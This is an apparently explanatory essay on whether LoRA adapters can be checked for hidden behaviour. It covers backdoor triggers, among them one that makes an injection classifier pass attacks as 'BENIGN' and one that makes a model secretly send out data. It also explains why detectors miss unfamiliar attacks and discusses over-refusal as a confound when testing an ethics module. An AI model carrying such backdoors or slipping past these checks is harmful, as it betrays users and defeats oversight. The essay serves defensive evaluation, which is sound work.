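A model may need only a very small added module to describe its trained behaviour accurately. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose risky gambles. With a rank-1 LoRA on one layer, the model described this preference correctly every time, and adding one fixed vector to the activations worked equally well. One of the questions was whether the model prefers risk or safety. A vector that pushes the model toward "risk" could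 produce both the gamble and the description, without the model examining its own behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work showing that such descriptions get worse when the behaviour depends on a trigger.

### Bad reasoning behind a good answer

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) studied reasoning more directly, using a model that could give moral answers even when its reasoning was not moral. The model was a version of GPT-2 that reasons in vectors instead of words by feeding its own activations back in as input. Ramjee had GPT-4o write moral and immoral reasoning for each of 12,000 short social situations. Training began with this written reasoning and gradually replaced it with vectors.

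Two triggers controlled the model. Trigger T accompanied immoral reasoning, and trigger O allowed an immoral answer only if T was also present. With T alone, 91.7% of answers were moral, compared with 12.4% with both triggers.

Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers, T and O, from prompts with only O. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only T from prompts with no trigger, although the model answered both morally. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% at the first reasoning vector to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early and suppresses it later.

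But T is the only difference between the prompts in both comparisons. A probe that detected only T would pass the test, and its accuracy could fall as the trace of T faded. Adding a third trigger that has no effect on the reasoning would help to show what the probe detects. If the probe also responded to that trigger, it would not be detecting immoral reasoning.

### Checking a module said to add ethical reasoning

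Suppose a supplier offers a LoRA said to add ethical reasoning. The check below is built from the methods already described. It is not a published procedure, and its numbers are invented.

The tester needs paired dilemmas, two versions of the same situation that differ in one relevant fact. For example, a colleague asks you to keep quiet about a billing error. In one version the customers have received refunds, and in the other they are still paying too much. The versions should be equally long and use similar words. People who haven't seen the module's training data should write them and agree beforehand on how the verdict ought to change. Each dilemma also needs a version with an irrelevant change, such as a different month for the error.

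For comparison, the tester runs 200 of these dilemmas on the host model alone, on the host with a written instruction to consider who is affected, and on the host with an adapter trained on an unrelated subject, such as cooking. The unrelated adapter should have the same rank as the adapter being tested, attach to the same matrices and be trained on equally long answers.

| Model | Verdict changed correctly with the relevant fact | Verdict changed with the irrelevant fact |
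|---|---|---|
| Bare host | 52% | 12% |
| Host with instruction | 71% | 13% |
| Host with wrong adapter | 55% | 12% |
| Host with ethics module | 74% | 11% |

Here the module beats the bare host by 22 points, so attaching it makes verdicts depend more on the relevant fact. The wrong adapter gains only 3 points, so the improvement doesn't come from any fine-tuning of this kind. The module's lead over the instruction is also 3 points, or six dilemmas, which could easily be chance. The host could evidently do most of this already, and the module saves the user from having to give the instruction. A much larger lead over the instruction would be better evidence of a new ability, but a better instruction might still match the module.

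If the last column had risen to 50% for the ethics module, it would have made the verdicts less stable, and the gain in the other column would mean little. The good result covers only one kind of fact, continuing harm. A module that responds to that may still ignore consent or a broken promise, and testing for each of these requires its own dilemmas.

**A causal test.** Suppose the supplier also says that a particular direction in the activations represents continuing harm. The tester can estimate such a direction from 100 other pairs by averaging the difference between the two versions and scaling the result to length 1. Call it d. If h₁ is the activation when customers are still paying too much and h₂ the activation when they have had refunds, the tester replaces h₁ with

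h′ = h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁) · d)d.

This changes only the part of h₁ that lies along d. With h₁ = (3, 1), h₂ = (1, 2) and d = (1, 0), the result is (1, 1).

To measure the effect, let s be the log probability of "report" minus that of "keep quiet". If s is 2.0 when customers are still paying, −1.0 when they have had refunds and 0.5 after the swap, then the swap has produced

(2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5

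of the full change. If random directions produce almost none, about half of this fact's influence on the verdict passes through d at that layer.

This result would leave open whether d represents the harm or the decision to report, since both differ between the versions. The tester can check with dilemmas in which ongoing harm calls for a different action, such as switching off the billing system. If d represents the harm, the same swap should make that action less likely.

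A further swap tests whether the module changes verdicts through d. The tester gives the host and the adapted model the same dilemma and puts the host's value along d into the adapted model, much as Haseeb and Tahir did with attention heads. If the verdict returns to the host's, the module works through d. If swapping along d also changes verdicts in the host alone, the module is probably strengthening something the host already used. If neither swap has an effect, the reasoning may be spread over many directions, so this would count against the supplier's claim about d but not against the module.

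A module can make a model look more ethical by making it less capable or more cautious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses this in its tests of emergent misalignment by pairing each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one and reporting capability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment. For the ethics module, the tester should measure general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmless requests, with and without the module. If the model refuses a third of ordinary questions about money with the module attached, its answers to the billing dilemmas may reflect general caution.

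The swaps need the same tests, because a damaged model may stop responding to a fact for reasons unrelated to ethics. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, keeping the model from writing to certain directions during training reduced misalignment but also made it much worse at playing a bad character on request. A module that did this to its host would be less useful to a novelist, and perhaps to anyone who wants help predicting what a dishonest person might do. Small tests can reveal a collapse in ability but miss a modest decline. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, tested mathematics with 30 questions, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points.

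## Can inspection rule out hidden content?

An inspector who finds a backdoor can prove it exists by typing the trigger, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the module is clean, because it may contain something the inspection couldn't detect. Nobody can try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁵⁸ different prompts of 50 tokens.

How much a clean inspection is worth depends on who made the module and who is checking it:

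- **A developer checking its own training** has the data, the settings and the exact host, and can retrain with some of the data left out. The main dangers are unintended side effects and bad examples in data that came from other people.
- **A buyer checking an honest supplier** gets truthful answers, but the supplier may not know about the problem. Someone may have poisoned the supplier's data, or the supplier may have tested the module on a different version of the host.
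- **A buyer checking a hostile supplier** can't rely on anything the supplier provides. The supplier can also run every published detector on the module before delivering it.

Most of the detection experiments described so far, including Bulut's, didn't test a supplier who was trying to evade the detector.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and the module handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound. Within that bound, a service that answers a million requests a day could fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

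This limit applies only to prompts from the same source, and only to failures that the tester would recognise. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, it has a 0.3% chance of appearing among the 3,000 test prompts, so a module that fails every time it sees the trigger would pass the test 99.7% of the time. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request.

A backdoor may respond to more than its exact trigger, which gives testers one advantage. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained LoRAs to recognise prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model. A backdoor made them label an injection as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. On a small Qwen model, other RFC references worked 96% of the time, while similar references to other standards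 worked only 17% of the time. On a small Llama model, almost any opening that started with "per" worked. A tester who tries many odd phrases may therefore activate a backdoor without finding its exact trigger, but can't predict which similar phrases will work.

### When most alarms are false

Bulut's comparison of model outputs, described earlier, flagged 41 of 48 backdoored LoRAs and 1 of 48 clean ones. Suppose a public hub has 100,000 adapters and one in 1,000 is backdoored. (That share is invented.) At the same rates, the detector would give these results:

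| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,081 | 97,819 | 99,900 |

Only 85 of the 2,166 flags (about 4%) are correct. A hub that deleted every flagged file would remove 24 clean adapters for each bad one. A buyer who needs just one adapter might still sensibly reject a flagged one if a good alternative exists. Passing the test lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,700.

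A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 41, the ratio of the two flag rates. If a second detector were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, flags from both would raise the probability to about 63%. If the two detectors used similar evidence, the second flag would raise the probability much less.

The false-alarm rate is very uncertain. One false alarm in 48 is 2.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 11.1%. If the detection rate stays at 41 in 48, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from under 1% to about 62%.

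Even that range is probably too narrow. Bulut used only eight random seeds to make the adapters, and adapters with the same seed shared trigger phrases and training tasks, so they are not 48 independent cases. Bulut also trained all the clean ones to write code for web requests, whereas a hub holds adapters for many kinds of tasks. For half the flags on this hub to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.085%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing roughly 3,500 clean adapters without a false alarm.

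### What low rank guarantees

The structure of a LoRA supports some claims about every possible input. For a single matrix, the module adds (α/r)BAx to the output. The length of this addition is at most σ₁ times the length of x, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the weight difference (α/r)BA. If σ₁ is 0.5 and x has length 10, the output moves by at most 5. The addition is also always a combination of the r directions described earlier.

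As in the small worked example earlier, the module adds nothing when Ax = 0. For a rank-8 LoRA on a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the vectors with Ax = 0 form a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions. Even so, a real activation will almost always have some component along the remaining eight, and training tends to align A with directions that are present in its inputs.

For a particular prompt, this guarantee can extend to the whole network. If Ax is zero at every adapted matrix and every token while the host runs alone, attaching the module changes nothing, because no layer receives a different input. Checking this requires running the host on that prompt, so the guarantee doesn't cover prompts that nobody has tried.

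The limit on size doesn't limit the effect on behaviour. Suppose the host model gives a score of 2.00 to a word that begins a refusal and 1.99 to one that begins a harmful answer. A module that adds 0.02 to the second score changes the model's choice, and the model then continues from the new word. Later layers can also magnify a change. If each of 40 layers could enlarge it by half, it could grow by a factor of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. That upper limit is correct but too large to be useful. Adding a second module can change the result again, even if both modules stay within their limits.

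A low rank can weaken a backdoor without preventing it. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 ordinary ones, Lelle's backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on normal prompts was 95% to 97% at all three ranks, so testing on those prompts would not have revealed the backdoor. The rank-one LoRAs that cause broad misalignment, described earlier, are another reason not to treat a low rank as a safety feature.

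### Detectors on attacks they weren't built for

*PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a neural network to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones by their weight differences. It is 98% to 100% accurate on the kinds of attack in its training set. The table shows its accuracy when trained on one kind of trigger and tested on others, using LoRAs that sort news articles by topic. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

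| Trained on | Tested on inserted sentence | Tested on inserted word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98% | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Inserted word | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sentence structure | 61% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| Writing style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

On unfamiliar triggers, the detector's accuracy was between 50% and 64% in eleven of twelve results. Its scores still ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones more often than chance, with AUROCs of 66% to 99%, so much of the failure comes from its decision threshold. Training on three kinds of trigger, with a modified method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. That is encouraging, but all four attacks poison the training data, and a hostile supplier could plant a backdoor in some other way.

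A detector can fail completely on adapters trained with a different method from the ones it was trained on. A version of *PEFTGuard* trained on ordinary LoRAs had an AUROC of zero on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, which means it gave every backdoored adapter a lower suspicion score than every clean one. A version trained on AdaLoRA modules made no mistakes, so the weights did contain evidence of the backdoors, but the first version scored it in the wrong direction.

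Lelle tested a simpler weight statistic, which measures how much the size of the change varies from matrix to matrix. It separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC fell to 65% on a 7-billion-parameter one. The test on the larger model had only four clean adapters, so this figure is rough. The cut-off chosen at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but needs labelled examples at that rank to choose a suitable cut-off.

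The performance of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector also depends on which layer the LoRA is attached to. They scored how easy it was to separate the two groups, with 0 for the worst setting they tried and 1 for the best. LoRAs at layer 21 scored 0.79, and LoRAs at layer 9 scored 0.07.

Running the module worked better across host models. Lelle put a set of odd phrases before ordinary prompts and recorded how often they changed the answer. Cut-offs chosen on the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on a small Llama. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the method still found 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. It did worse with a second trigger, a sentence about an administrator's token, because that backdoor didn't respond to any of the other kinds of phrase. Lelle allows the attacker full control over training, but the experiments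 only add poisoned examples, so they don't test the method against someone trying to evade it.

A supplier who controls the weights can also defeat some self-report tools. The developers of introspection adapters reply that they assumed a company trains a model on a customer's data and then checks the result itself, so the customer never has access to the weights. That is a reasonable use, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished module from a stranger.

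### A theoretical limit

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, provided that certain cryptographic problems are hard. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to alter a few details of any application so that the model approves it. The bank can't tell this model from one without a backdoor.

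"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to plant a backdoor in any classifier. An efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers, and who lacks the backdoor's secret key, cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

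Their other main result holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks with a single layer of random features. In this result, the trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

If their assumptions hold, the two results rule out an efficient detector that works on every network. Neither proves that someone can hide an undetectable backdoor in a LoRA for a language model when the buyer can read its weights.

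*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors in a class of deep networks where the honest and backdoored versions are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The networks must start with a fixed random matrix, and their later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions for visible weights, people without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the key allows.

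AI models have recently found new weaknesses in cryptography, which raises the question of whether the assumptions still hold. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said that they don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards include digital signature schemes, and the result for testers who see only answers needs only one secure scheme, so it still stands.

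The results for visible weights rest on other problems, including one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews incidents in cryptography, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack would need far more computation against the current standards than attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind that matters here, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. This assumption therefore also stands for now. Neither announcement concerns sparse PCA, a statistical problem behind another of the 2022 constructions.

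The prospects are better for finding backdoors that come only from poisoned data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can use the same training to learn to recognise it. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data alone to install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument, since every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

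This helps most after an attack, when investigators have records of inputs that set off the backdoor. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar module has no such records. The argument also doesn't cover a hostile supplier who edits the weights directly.

### Evidence from outside the file

If inspection can't settle the question, a buyer can ask for evidence of how the supplier made the module. Han and colleagues reported that shared adapters often come with little such evidence. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, also warn of missing audit trails. They say that software component lists and code reviews are nearly useless for spotting a backdoored model.

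**Training records** list the host version, data, settings and people involved. They can reveal a mismatched host or a suspect dataset, but they are most useful when the supplier is honest, because a hostile supplier can invent them.

**Signed provenance** attaches a digital signature to the file and its records. The signature shows that they came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed them since. This protects the buyer against a file swapped in transit, and makes it harder for the supplier to deny responsibility later. But a supplier can sign a backdoored module as easily as a clean one. The new weaknesses in cryptography matter more for provenance than for the theory, because a provenance system depends on the specific signature scheme it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

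Retraining the module from disclosed data gives much stronger protection than inspection. The buyer trains a new module and discards the supplier's file, so nothing the supplier hid directly in the weights survives. This is realistic for many LoRAs, such as Lelle's, which took at most 200 training steps. The buyer should also choose the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that tampering with those alone can be enough to plant a backdoor.

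Poisoned data would still poison the new module, but the buyer can now search the training examples and retrain without the suspicious ones. Some harmful examples may look innocent, as did the number lists that gave a model a preference for cats. A supplier may also refuse to share data that is private or valuable.

In principle, the supplier could instead prove mathematically that it carried out the agreed training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof is also suitable only when the supplier provides just the computing power. If the supplier also chooses the data and the method, a proof that it followed its own plan is little evidence that the plan was sound.

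**Limits on use** don't require the buyer to know what the module contains. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for controlling such systems, reproduced a demonstration in which a backdoored LoRA makes a model secretly send out data while writing a normal reply. A model that has no tool for sending data can't do this, whatever its weights contain. A network that allows connections only to approved addresses would stop code with Bulut's backdoor from reaching the attacker's server. Operators can also attach the module only for the task it was made for, and only in combinations they have tested.

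These limits work less well when the answer itself is harmful. Lelle's LoRA needs no tools and has only two possible answers, "INJECTION" and "BENIGN". With the trigger, it still lets an attack through by labeling it "BENIGN". An operator could guard against this by having a second classifier from an unrelated source check the same prompts, or by not letting a single label decide whether a prompt gets through.
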